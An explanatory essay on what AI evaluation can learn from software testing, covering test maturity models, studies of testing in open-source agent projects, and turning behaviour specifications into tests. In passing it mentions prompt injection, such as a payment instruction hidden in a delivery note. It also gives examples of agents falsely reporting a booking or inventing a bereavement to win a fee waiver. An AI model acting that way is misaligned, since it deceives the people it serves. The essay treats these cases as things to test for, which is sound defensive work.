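# What AI testing can learn from software testing

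## Basic ideas of software testing and AI evaluation

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs, under controlled conditions, to find out whether it does what it should. AI evaluation is a newer practice that measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, usually by giving it many tasks and scoring the results. Their aims overlap, but different groups of people developed them. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025), a review of AI testing, found a "structural disconnection" between the software engineering and AI research communities. It is still unclear how much of what software testers know about specifying behaviour, choosing cases and judging results is useful to people building AI systems, and where it stops working.

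### Testing one function

The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* uses a small function called `next_date`, which takes a year, a month and a day and returns the date of the following day. One test calls the function with 31 January 2011 and compares the answer with 1 February 2011. The test passes if the two match and fails otherwise. An automated test needs little more than an input, an expected result, a comparison and a verdict. Tests of larger programs also need some preparation, such as an empty database, so that leftovers from earlier runs cannot affect the result.

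The *system under test* is whatever the test runs. Here it is one function, but it could be a model, an agent or a whole product. The expected result comes from a *specification*, a statement of what the system should do, which for `next_date` is the rules of the calendar. A *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether a result is right, such as a wall calendar in this case.

A collection of tests is a *test suite*. The chapter's suite for `next_date` makes eight comparisons. Suppose the programmer remembered that every fourth year is a leap year but forgot that most century years are not. The line of code with the wrong rule is a *defect*. The function still gives the right answer for the dates in 2011, 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2028, so seven comparisons pass. The eighth fails because, given 28 February 1900, the function returns 29 February instead of 1 March. That wrong output is a *failure*.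 The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, explains in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) that a person makes an error, the error produces a defect, and the defect may cause a failure when the code runs. Some defects cause failures only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

Now suppose the programmer made a different mistake and treated every century year as an ordinary year. The function is wrong again, because years divisible by 400, such as 2000, are leap years. This time all eight comparisons pass, because the suite has no test for the 400-year rule.

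Tests also differ in how much they run at once. A *unit test* runs one small piece, such as `next_date`. An integration test runs several pieces together, and a *system test* runs the whole product from end to end. If an online shop used `next_date` to work out the last day for returning goods, a system test might place an order, move the clock forward and try to return the goods. System testing by the customer or end users is usually called acceptance testing.

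### Testing within quality assurance

*Quality Assurance Basics* uses *quality assurance* for all methods of finding out whether software is good, including some that never run it. In code review, colleagues read a change before it is added to the codebase. In static analysis, a tool scans the code for suspicious patterns, such as a single equals sign where the programmer probably meant a comparison. Process checks examine whether the team documents its requirements and keeps track of known bugs. In the 1980s, many teams used Fagan inspections, in which several reviewers study a piece of finished code separately and then as a group. Studies found that these inspections caught more bugs than any other method, including testing, but they went out of fashion because they are very slow and expensive.

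ISTQB instead counts reviews and static analysis as "static testing" and reserves "quality assurance" for work on the processes that produce the software. The difference is only one of labels, but it confuses people who read both literatures. The wider sense of quality assurance is more useful for a comparison with AI because it limits "testing" to running the system, which is what most AI evaluation consists of.

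A second, more important distinction is between *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether it meets its users' needs in the place where they use it. A `next_date` that meets its specification perfectly is still no help to a shop that counts its return period in working days. ISTQB calls it a fallacy to expect verification alone to make a system succeed, because a team can test every stated requirement, fix every defect it finds and still deliver a system that doesn't meet its users' needs.

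### How testing separated from debugging

Testing can make a program fail. Debugging is the work of reproducing that failure, then finding and removing the defect that caused it. Early programmers did not treat testing and debugging as separate jobs. *The growth of software testing* (Gelperin and Hetzel, 1988), a history of the field, calls the years up to 1956 the debugging-oriented period. It calls the years from 1957 to 1978 demonstration-oriented, because the purpose of testing in those years was to show that the program worked.

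Glenford Myers attacked that purpose in his book *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. In the chapter *The Psychology of Testing*, he defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors". He argued that people steer towards whatever goal they have set, often without noticing, so somebody who wants to show that `next_date` works will try today's date, while somebody who wants to break it will try February 1900. On this view, a test succeeds when it finds an error. In the third edition, Myers, Sandler and Badgett (2011) recalled a rule of thumb from 1979 that testing took about half the time of a typical project and more than half its cost, and they thought it still held.

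Gelperin and Hetzel called the period that began with Myers "destruction-oriented". After it they placed an evaluation-oriented period in the mid-1980s, when teams began to check quality throughout development, and then a prevention-oriented one, which they saw beginning as they wrote. Testing can help prevent defects because a tester who has to write down an expected result early on soon discovers where the requirements are incomplete or contradictory. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a guide to the profession's body of knowledge, accordingly says test planning should start early in the requirements work.

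The actual history was less neatly divided than these periods. *Debugging Techniques* (Lauesen, 1979), published in the same year as Myers's book, still used the phrase "Debugging (or program testing)" as if the two were one activity. Ten years later, the distinction had reached hobbyists. ST-Log (1989), a magazine for owners of Atari computers, told its readers that engineering prevents bugs, testing detects them and debugging corrects them.

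### Building and measuring an AI system

Somebody wrote the instructions in `next_date`, and a programmer can open it and read the leap-year rule. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from *training* instead, so it has no line of code that states such a rule. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) describes the process for a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at small random values. Training software feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the known correct answer, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. It repeats this for all the examples, usually many times. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained on huge collections of text and produce a reply by predicting likely continuations.

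A model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers divide their data. They train on one part, use a second part to compare and tune versions of the model, and keep back a third, the *held-out test data*, for a final check. Machine-learning practitioners call the second part the validation set, which is unrelated to validation in the tester's sense. "Regression" also has two meanings, since testers use it when a change has broken something and data scientists use it for predicting a number.

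A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an AI system real problem reports from public software projects and runs each project's own test suite on the proposed repair. The repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and no other test breaks. Some AI evaluations therefore include ordinary software tests. An *evaluation harness* is the program that hands out the tasks, records what happens and adds up the score.

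SWE-bench Verified measures *agents*. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or running code, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. The *agent harness* is the ordinary code that passes messages to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The AI company Anthropic points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes the *transcript*, the full record of one attempt, from the *outcome*, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

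In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make the system do something harmful, such as reveal private data or give instructions for a weapon. ISTQB describes conversations of 15 to 20 turns in which the red-teamer changes approach after each reply, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. Red teaming is the AI practice closest to Myers's definition of testing, because the people doing it want the system to fail. A developer who publishes a benchmark score is usually closer to the demonstration-oriented tester of the 1960s.

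### Testing and evaluation

In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) looked for a counterpart to each standard software testing term in the testing of supervised models, which are models trained on labelled examples. Their running example was a model that recognises German traffic signs.

| Concept | Testing a software component | Testing a supervised model |
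|---|---|---|
| System under test | The program code | The trained model, since testing the training algorithm alone does not reveal what the model does |
| Specification | In principle complete and checkable | Partial: a data sample and a description of the intended conditions of use |
| Test case | An input and expected result designed for a particular purpose | One labelled data point, such as a photograph and the name of the sign in it |
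| When to stop | When the tests cover enough of the requirements or code | Usually when the test data runs out |
| Result | Pass or fail for each case | A total, such as the percentage correct |
| After a bad result | Find the fault and fix it | Build a new model and collect new test data |

The last row shows the most fundamental difference. When `next_date` fails on 28 February 1900, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and run the same test again. When the sign model misreads a snow-covered stop sign, there is no faulty line to find, and Jöckel and colleagues conclude that a trained model contains nothing equivalent to a fault. Developers therefore learn little from a single failure about what to repair. They look at the overall results instead, and require something like 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. A software tester would keep the failed test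 permanently, but AI developers need new test data for the next model, because its builders may by then have used their knowledge of the old set.

The mapping covers only supervised models, and an agent has other parts besides its model. The agent harness, the tools and the instructions given to the model can all contain defects in the traditional software sense, which someone can find and fix. Jöckel and colleagues could not identify a way for the model's weights to contain such defects.

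Usage has still not settled. Anthropic calls an evaluation "a test for an AI system". In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), consultants at Thoughtworks, insist that testing and evaluation are different because nobody can verify that an AI system is correct, only grow more confident in it. This overstates the contrast, because passing tests never proved ordinary software correct either, as the year 2000 example for `next_date` shows. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them more usefully. It defines evaluation as assessing how an agent behaves and performs, and testing as checking that the system as built does what its makers intended and continues to do so as the code changes.

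The same researchers studied the unit tests in 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, less than 5% to the part that relies on the model, and about 1% to the prompts, which are the model's written instructions. Some of these teams may evaluate the model in other ways, which a count of unit tests would miss. Even so, developers seem to concentrate their tests on the code they already know how to test.

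In practice, testing differs from evaluation mostly in that somebody has fixed a requirement in advance. *Quality Assurance Basics* includes a test that loads a model, measures its accuracy on labelled data and fails unless the accuracy is above 0.9. The threshold makes this code a test rather than just an evaluation, and a programmer can run it after every change along with the tests for `next_date`.

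### A refund agent

An imaginary online shop uses an agent for customer service. The checks below follow a refund task that Anthropic sketches in its guide. The agent can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, search the shop's documents, issue a refund, send a confirmation and pass the case to a human. When a question comes in, a search step finds relevant passages in the refund policy and delivery terms and adds them to what the model reads. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The agent must verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and a human must approve any refund above $100.

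In one task, an angry customer might ask an agent to refund $80 for a kettle that arrived dented 17 days earlier. Afterwards, the evaluation harness checks that the payment records show exactly one $80 refund and that the ticket is closed. It also checks the transcript to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A second language model grades the replies for tone, clarity and agreement with the policy. The separate checks are necessary because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. For example, if it refunds the right customer without verifying her identity, the payment records will still be correct.

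The system under test can be one part of the shop's agent or the whole agent. A unit test can check the function that counts the 30 days, and an integration test can check whether the search step returns the current policy or last year's. An evaluation of the whole agent can use a few hundred tasks like the kettle example. A red team might pose as the shop's manager and demand a $900 refund, or hide an instruction to pay in a document that the agent will read.

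Some cases have no expected result yet. The policy does not mention a customer who writes on day 31 because she was in hospital on day 30. Two people at the shop could give different answers, and nobody can write the test until they agree on one.

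## What mature testing means and how AI practice compares

The two people at the shop who disagree about the day-31 refund might settle the question before launch or discover their disagreement when the customer complains. Which happens depends a good deal on how the shop organises its testing. *Test maturity* is the degree to which an organisation plans, repeats, measures and improves its testing instead of improvising it.

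### The five levels of test maturity

In 1996 Ilene Burnstein, Taratip Suwannasart and C. R. Carlson of the Illinois Institute of Technology published the Testing Maturity Model (TMM), a five-level scale. They based it on the Capability Maturity Model, which rates an organisation's whole software development process. TMM's successor is the Test Maturity Model integration (TMMi), which the TMMi Foundation owns and develops. In these names, "model" means a description of good practice, not a trained AI model.

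| Level | Name in TMM | Name in TMMi | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Tests ad hoc, cannot repeat its results and has no standard of quality |
| 2 | Definition | Managed | Has a test strategy, plans and test cases based on requirements |
| 3 | Integration | Defined | Makes testing part of the whole development cycle, chooses tests by risk and gives testers some independence from developers |
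| 4 | Management and measurement | Measured | Tests at every stage, reviews requirements and designs, and agrees on quality criteria for all its products |
| 5 | Optimization | Optimization | Tests and improves the testing process itself, and tries to prevent defects as well as find them |

The levels roughly follow the order of Gelperin and Hetzel's history, in which testing began as debugging and ended as prevention. An organisation at TMM's level 2 starts testing only when the product is complete, which looks odd today because it means discovering any contradiction in the requirements about as late as possible.

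At level 1, the developer of the refund agent changes the prompt, types three or four messages into the chat window and releases the new version if the replies look right. When a customer complains that the agent refused a valid refund, nobody can check whether last week's version would have refused it too, because nobody kept the old prompt or the conversations.

At level 2, the team turns the refund policy into written requirements (30 days, identity before payment, human approval above $100) and writes tasks for each. Anybody on the team can rerun these tasks and get a comparable report. However, the team runs them in the last week before launch. If the team then finds that the search step returns last year's policy, the shop has to either launch late or launch with a known defect.

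At level 3, testing begins when the project does. Before anyone writes a prompt, the team asks which failures would harm the shop most and decides that paying a stranger is much worse than sending a curt reply. So it writes many more tasks about identity than about tone, and gives the work to someone who is not building the agent.

A shop at level 4 has agreed on minimum quality standards for its website and telephone service as well as its agent. For example, it might accept no more than one wrongful payment in 10,000 refund requests. Colleagues review the policy and the agent's design before anything is built, and could notice then that the policy does not mention hospital stays. The team also compares the failures its tests found with those that customers reported, to estimate roughly how much its tests miss.

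At level 5, the team studies its own testing. After each wrongful refund, it asks why no task caught the problem and how the defect got in. It might find that several failures in one year came from the word "delivery", which one document uses for the day a parcel leaves the warehouse and another for the day it arrives. Rewriting the two documents would prevent the next failure of this kind, while adding another test would only catch it.

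Few teams fit neatly into one level. A start-up may have no test plan and still investigate every failure carefully. TMMi nevertheless arranges its practices in stages, which, according to the TMMi Foundation's *Model Aims and Objectives*, gives organisations a clear order of priority for their improvements. Accredited assessors can examine organisations against the criteria, and the Foundation certifies those that comply.

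The Foundation released version 2.0 of TMMi in June 2026. iSQI, an exam provider authorised by the Foundation, describes the main changes on the page for its new exam, *TMMi® Test Maturity Model Integration Professional (TMMi-P) v2.0*. The new version is about 30% shorter, gives more attention to teams that release software continuously, and adds a level 2 process area called "Implementation and Habit". Most of the new AI guidance that iSQI describes is about using AI as a tool for testers, but the exam syllabus also covers testing AI-based systems. TMMi keeps its five levels and has no separate scale for AI, so a team testing a refund agent would climb the same levels as a team testing a payroll program.

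The CMMI Institute, which maintains the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, has a new framework with a similar name, AI Maturity (AIM). ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* describes it as a way to assess how organisations implement AI and link it to measurable results. This is broader than testing, since a company could adopt AI in an orderly way while buying all of it from suppliers and testing little of it.

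### Process, technique and evidence

People use "mature testing" to mean an orderly process, sound technique, or good evidence that the product works. These often go together, but a team can have any one without the others. TMM and TMMi mainly describe process.

A team can have an orderly testing process and still use poor technique. Suppose the refund team has a test plan, a named owner for every task and a complete archive of results, all of which an assessor would approve of. But all 300 of its tasks involve polite customers who ask for less than $60 within two weeks of delivery. No task comes near the 30-day limit or the $100 limit, so an agent that ignored both would pass.

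Now suppose an engineer working alone tries refunds of $100.00 and $100.01, orders from 30 and 31 days ago, and a delivery note with a hidden instruction to pay. She finds two serious defects in an afternoon. Her technique is good, but she keeps the notes on her own laptop, and nobody can repeat her tests after she changes jobs.

Evidence can also come from outside testing. Suppose the shop releases its agent without a test plan, and six months later its accountants check all 40,000 refunds against the policy and find nine wrong. This is better evidence about the agent than the 300 easy tasks could give, but the shop got it by experimenting on its customers, and it may not hold after the next change to the prompt or the model.

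Excellent testing processes and techniques do not make a product good. They may show convincingly that an agent has a serious fault, such as sending money to strangers. A certificate of test maturity therefore describes an organisation, and a buyer who wants to know about the agent still has to ask for the test results.

### The dispute over testing standards

Testers disagree about the value of an orderly process. Around 1990, writers including Cem Kaner and James Bach began to challenge the older literature, which assumed that testers would have a complete specification and full access to the source code. They argued that testers must learn to work with uncertainty and constant change. The context-driven school, which grew out of this work, regards testing as a set of skills for choosing or inventing a practice that suits the situation. In 2005 Bach concluded that there are no "best practices"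 in testing, because no practice is better than every alternative in every context.

The argument became a public fight over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a family of international standards for software testing. The first three parts, published in 2013, cover concepts, test processes and test documentation. In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing, a group close to the context-driven school, started a petition asking ISO to withdraw these parts and suspend work on the rest. ISO standards are supposed to rest on consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. The petitioners said many professional testers opposed the standard and that no such consensus existed.

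They also objected to the standard's content, which they thought would push teams towards writing documents at the expense of testing. An organisation could follow the standard fully and still test badly, like the refund team with 300 easy tasks. Some critics added that the people who promote standards often sell training and consultancy in them.

Stuart Reid, who led the ISO working group, was among those who defended the standard. They pointed out that it is voluntary, that experts can join the work through their national standards bodies, and that organisations may leave parts out if they explain why. They also said that the standard has room for agile projects and for exploratory testing, in which the tester uses the result of each test to design the next. Other testers saw no conflict because they had never taken "best practice" to mean a practice that suits everybody.

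The reply about voluntary use is weaker than it sounds. Once a customer writes a standard into a contract, it is no longer voluntary for the tester, who must justify whatever she leaves out. The reply about tailoring is stronger, since Bach's principle does not rule out practices that are worthwhile almost everywhere. A team of three building a refund agent may not need a forty-page test plan, but it is hard to think of a team that would be better off not knowing which version of the prompt it tested.

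Exploratory testing has the same trade-off. It is as flexible as red teaming, but a team that designs no tests in advance misses an early chance to find gaps in its requirements, and has trouble showing what it covered or repeating what it did. Many teams compromise with a *test charter*, a short statement of what to investigate that leaves the method open. A charter for the refund agent might be to spend an hour trying to get a refund on someone else's order.

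The TMMi Foundation sides with the standard in this dispute. It has worked with the ISO group responsible for 29119 since 2014 and wants to align TMMi with the standard's concepts and definitions. Certible's *TMMi Model Framework Version 1.3 and TMMi Professional exam 2023 released* reports that the previous version of TMMi already used example documents that follow part 3 of the standard. The context-driven objections to 29119 therefore apply to much of TMMi. They also apply fairly strongly to AI, because teams building agents normally work with incomplete specifications and constant change, the conditions that the context-driven writers took as their starting point.

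### Whether higher maturity means fewer defects

The dispute would be easier to settle if organisations at higher levels clearly shipped better software. The TMMi Foundation cites its worldwide survey of TMMi users. In that survey, 88% reported benefits in effectiveness or product quality, such as reduced product risks, and 77% reported benefits in efficiency, such as more productive testing.

This is weak evidence about defects. The survey asked organisations that had already chosen TMMi whether it was helping them, and people who have spent money and effort on a programme tend to think well of it. The Foundation quotes no defect counts and makes no comparison with similar organisations that did not use TMMi. The survey may also have missed organisations that gave up on TMMi.

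The supporting literature has a similar problem. The TMMi Foundation's *Papers & Case Studies* lists 24 papers, and Erik van Veenendaal, the editor of TMMi, wrote or co-wrote 17 of them. Most of the seven case studies are about organisations that had reached a particular level or obtained a certificate. They can show how an organisation improved its testing, but they are poor evidence of how often such efforts fail.

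Better evidence would be difficult to collect. A researcher could count the failures that customers report for each release, before and after an organisation moves up a level, and compare the change with that in similar organisations that stayed at the same level. Counting defects found in testing would be misleading, because a team at level 1 hardly looks for defects and so records few. Even a drop in customer-reported failures might not be due to the higher level, since a well-run company may both climb the levels and write better code.

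The TMMi Foundation's survey shows that most TMMi users believe the model helps them, but not how many fewer defects a level 4 organisation ships than a level 2 one. A low level of maturity in AI testing would therefore not by itself prove that AI products are less reliable, though it is plausible that a team works better when it can repeat its tests and knows what it tested.

### What open-source agent projects test

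The levels describe organisations, and outsiders can rarely see how an AI company organises its testing. But researchers can examine the tests in public code. Two large studies have done this for agents, though they counted different things.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 open-source agents selected in May 2026, each with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Each project had to use a language model, include something a person could run or install, and give the model at least one way to act, such as running commands or controlling a browser. Projects did not need to have tests. Nearly half were coding assistants or agents that automate software engineering. The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, configuration and tests, and counted the projects with each of four overlapping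 kinds of testing.

| Kind of testing | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Some evaluation, benchmark, adversarial or red-team path | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, adversarial, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a delivery note. Tests for it are rare even where the danger is visible. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted material could influence a later action, and 44 of them (97.8%) had no matching adversarial test.

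A project can test security and still be among the 95% without adversarial tests. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests that check that it cannot visit forbidden sites and that the page content given to the model does not contain passwords. But none of its tests gives the agent a malicious page to see how it responds.

Safeguards are more common than tests of safeguards. Among the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation control, and 103 had a sandbox or similar isolation. Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful route have a test that fails when someone removes the control. For the refund agent, this test would request $900 without human approval and fail if any money moved. Without this test, a programmer could accidentally delete the approval step and still see every other test pass.

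These counts show only whether something exists, not how good it is. A project with one trivial test and a project with thousands of careful ones both count among the 137. The researchers used a language model to help find and summarise relevant files, then checked the candidates by hand. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often reviewers agreed independently.

Hasan and colleagues instead counted individual tests and found that most of the testing effort goes to the predictable parts of agents. They extracted 15,964 test functions from the 39 frameworks and 110,891 from the 439 applications. They then read random samples of 377 and 382 of these functions, respectively, and classified each by the part of the agent it tested.

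| Part of the agent | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| The four most tested groups of parts together | 65% | 75.6% |
| The part in which the model interprets goals and plans | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

The headline figure of "over 70%" is a rounded summary of the second row. Besides tools and workflows, the four groups include logs and outputs, and limits such as timeouts and access controls. The figures for the model come from 18 tests in one sample and 19 in the other. By a rough calculation, 18 out of 377 is compatible with a true share between 3% and 7%, a range that doesn't change the overall conclusion.

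The classification adds more uncertainty than the sampling. Two researchers labelled 15% of the tests independently, and at first they agreed only moderately on what each test was testing, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A third researcher helped resolve the conflicts, and one of the first two then labelled the remaining tests alone. The 5% also leaves out at least some tests that depend on the model's behaviour, because they were classified under other headings. For example, one application's test uses a language model to judge whether an agent's answer names the right company. Hasan and colleagues found tests of this type only among those for tools and outputs.

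The neglect of prompts is harder to excuse. Hasan and colleagues describe a hypothetical home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After the supplier updates the language model, the assistant sometimes just asks whether the person would like a lamp on. The agent's code hasn't changed, and all its unit tests still pass. A developer needs tests that run the actual prompt with the actual model to notice the change, and the sample contains almost none.

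### How the selection affects the results

Hasan and colleagues chose projects that had tests, so their study cannot show how common testing is. Among the applications, 1,144 projects had enough activity and contributors, but only 439 (38%) had at least two test files. The researchers excluded the other 705. They also excluded five of 46 frameworks because they had no test files.

The 38% is far below the 87.3% that Dai and colleagues found, but the two groups of projects are very different. Dai and colleagues looked only at projects with at least 100 stars, while Hasan and colleagues set no such minimum for applications. Hasan and colleagues also recognised a test file only if its name began with "test_", the usual Python convention, so they would have missed tests with other names. Most likely, popular agents usually have conventional tests and many obscure ones have few or none.

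The ten largest application projects also contain about 70% of all the applications' test functions. Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so around 270 of the 382 tests they read probably came from those ten projects. Their percentages therefore describe the typical test better than the typical project.

### A baseline from ordinary software

None of these numbers shows that AI developers test worse than other programmers. Showing that would require examining ordinary projects of similar age, size and popularity in the same way, which Dai and colleagues did not do. Hasan and colleagues partially compare the techniques in their samples with figures from earlier studies of machine-learning applications and ordinary software.

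| Technique | Agent frameworks | Agent applications | Machine-learning applications | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running one test with many different inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% | not studied | 9.0% |
| Checking that bad input produces the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% | 24.5% | 8.1% |
| Checking that an output contains a certain item | 15.9% | 21.6% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| Checking that the code made the right call to a stand-in for another service | 14.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
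| Judging the output with DeepEval, a tool that uses a language model | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agent developers look at least as diligent as programmers of ordinary software on the first four techniques. For example, they repeat a test with different inputs about three times as often. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as an adaptation to unpredictable models, but it might equally reflect the habits of Python programmers, whose testing tools make such repetition easy.

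The baseline is uncertain because its figures come from several studies with different methods and programming languages. In the table, 4.0% of tests in ordinary software check calls to a stand-in service, but elsewhere in the same paper, Hasan and colleagues cite a study that found 41%. The 10% to 14.5% for agents falls between these two estimates, so it could be higher or lower than the share in ordinary software.

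In older machine-learning projects, tests of the model took up 24–30% of the effort, according to an earlier study that Hasan and colleagues cite, compared with about 5% for agents. A team that trains its own model has to test it, whereas most teams building agents rent a model and may expect the supplier to have tested it. But the supplier cannot have tested it with a particular shop's prompt, tools and refund policy, so neither side does some of the testing.

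A project's popularity makes little difference to which testing techniques it uses. Hasan and colleagues compared the ten most popular frameworks with the rest and found a statistically reliable difference in only one technique, the use of checks on stand-in services. The ten most popular applications did not differ reliably from the others in any technique.

### What public repositories leave out

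A count of unit tests misses other evaluations, some of which are public. Alibaba's web research agent DeepResearch, for example, has files of evaluation questions and scripts that run them. Dai and colleagues counted this as an evaluation path, and they found some kind of evaluation path in half the projects they studied.

Other work never reaches a public repository. A company may evaluate its agent on a commercial platform, keep its tasks private because they contain customer data, or pay people to read conversations every week. The shop with the refund agent would probably do all its testing in private, so neither study could include it. Public code also reveals little about process. A repository can contain a test of the $100 limit without showing who decides on a release or whether a failed test would stop one.

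The largest gap concerns the laboratories that train the models. Dai and colleagues included two command-line programming agents from these laboratories, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Gemini CLI's repository contains public evaluations that check, among other things, whether the agent picks the expected tools, delegates parts of a task and handles background processes. These evaluations provide evidence about the agent and the code around its model, but not about how Google evaluated the model itself before release, how many versions failed, or what the company decided after seeing the results.

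## Deciding whether an AI system's output is correct

Every test needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, and for AI systems this is often the hardest part to supply. Without it, a repository can contain thousands of tests that accept wrong results. The refund agent's kettle task was easy to judge because the policy determines the right answer and the payment records show what happened. The message the agent sent with the refund was harder to judge because hundreds of different messages would have been fine.

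### Turning a requirement into something testable

"Refund only eligible customers" is nearly testable. The policy defines who is eligible, so a tester can set up an order delivered 17 days ago, run the agent and check the payment records. She can work out the right result beforehand, and a colleague would get the same one. The policy still doesn't cover the customer who was in hospital on day 30, but the shop can fix that by adding one sentence.

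"Be helpful" gives the tester no such result. If a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she has used twice, one colleague may want a one-line answer and another the full rule with a link. To test for helpfulness, the shop has to replace the word with statements that somebody can check:

- The reply answers every question the customer asked.
- A refusal names the rule behind it.
- The agent does not ask for an order number that the customer has already given.
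- An agent that cannot solve the problem offers to pass the case to a human.

An agent could satisfy all four statements and still annoy people, for instance by answering a simple question in 600 words. The shop would then add a statement about length. The list will never fully define helpfulness, but two people can check whether the agent satisfies each statement and argue about whether that statement belongs on the list.

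OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar case for the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It argues that "be helpful and safe" is not enough, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. If that were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate it. OpenAI's standard for a good rule is close to a tester's. A reader should be able to answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule.

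A checkable statement can still be too loose or too strict. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the order of the copy will pass a function that also rearranges the original, while a test that requires one particular order for two items with equal rank will fail a correct function. Tests of the refund agent can go wrong in the same ways. A test that checks only for an $80 refund passes an agent that also cancels the customer's other orders, and a test that checks for the words "your refund has been processed" fails an agent that writes "we've sent the $80 back to your card".

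### Developers' behaviour documents as specifications

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and the latest version on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values the company has now organised it around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Model Spec and Anthropic's comparable document, its constitution for Claude, are both partial specifications.

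The Model Spec is most definite about whose instructions take priority. Each rule and instruction has an authority level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order set in September 2025 is, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users can change the defaults but not the hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. A model may adopt an informal tone if the conversation suggests that someone prefers it, but it needs an explicit instruction to stop being objective. A user who asks for a comic insult can generally get one, despite a low-ranking rule against abuse.

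The same reply can be right in one conversation and wrong in another, so a test has to include who asked for what. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The right response is one haiku, because the developer's instruction takes priority over the user's.

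Some rules for agents are just as definite. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that books a business trip to London within an agreed budget of $4,000. The model must not exceed the budget, even if doing so would benefit the user. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A tester could check the first case by adding up the bookings, and the second by checking whether the model claimed in the transcript that a relative had died.

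Other rules leave more to judgement. For side effects, OpenAI lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises, which the model must balance against finishing the job quickly and well, but it gives no formula for doing so. Clubic also describes a user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him once and then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking. These examples don't cover every case, so a tester still has to decide whether the model should ask about, say, a birthday cake for a colleague.

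In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't show what to do in difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had described its examples as usually hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Easy examples are still useful to a tester, since a model that gets them wrong has a serious problem. But they don't help her write the expected result for a case on which careful readers disagree.

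Claude's constitution is harder to turn into tests than OpenAI's Model Spec, at least as thezvi describes them. He contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October version of the Model Spec widened the difference. A single reply can be enough to show that a model broke a rule, but judging its character takes many conversations. Testers would have to choose situations in which a trait such as honesty rules out a certain action. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can cover everything important, such as communicating uncertainty well or keeping track of what somebody wants over time.

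Neither document can replace the shop's own specification. OpenAI says that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it does not set the shop's policy on refunds on day 31. The Model Spec is also partly a target. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, so a failed test may reveal a gap that OpenAI already knows about but has not yet trained the model to close.

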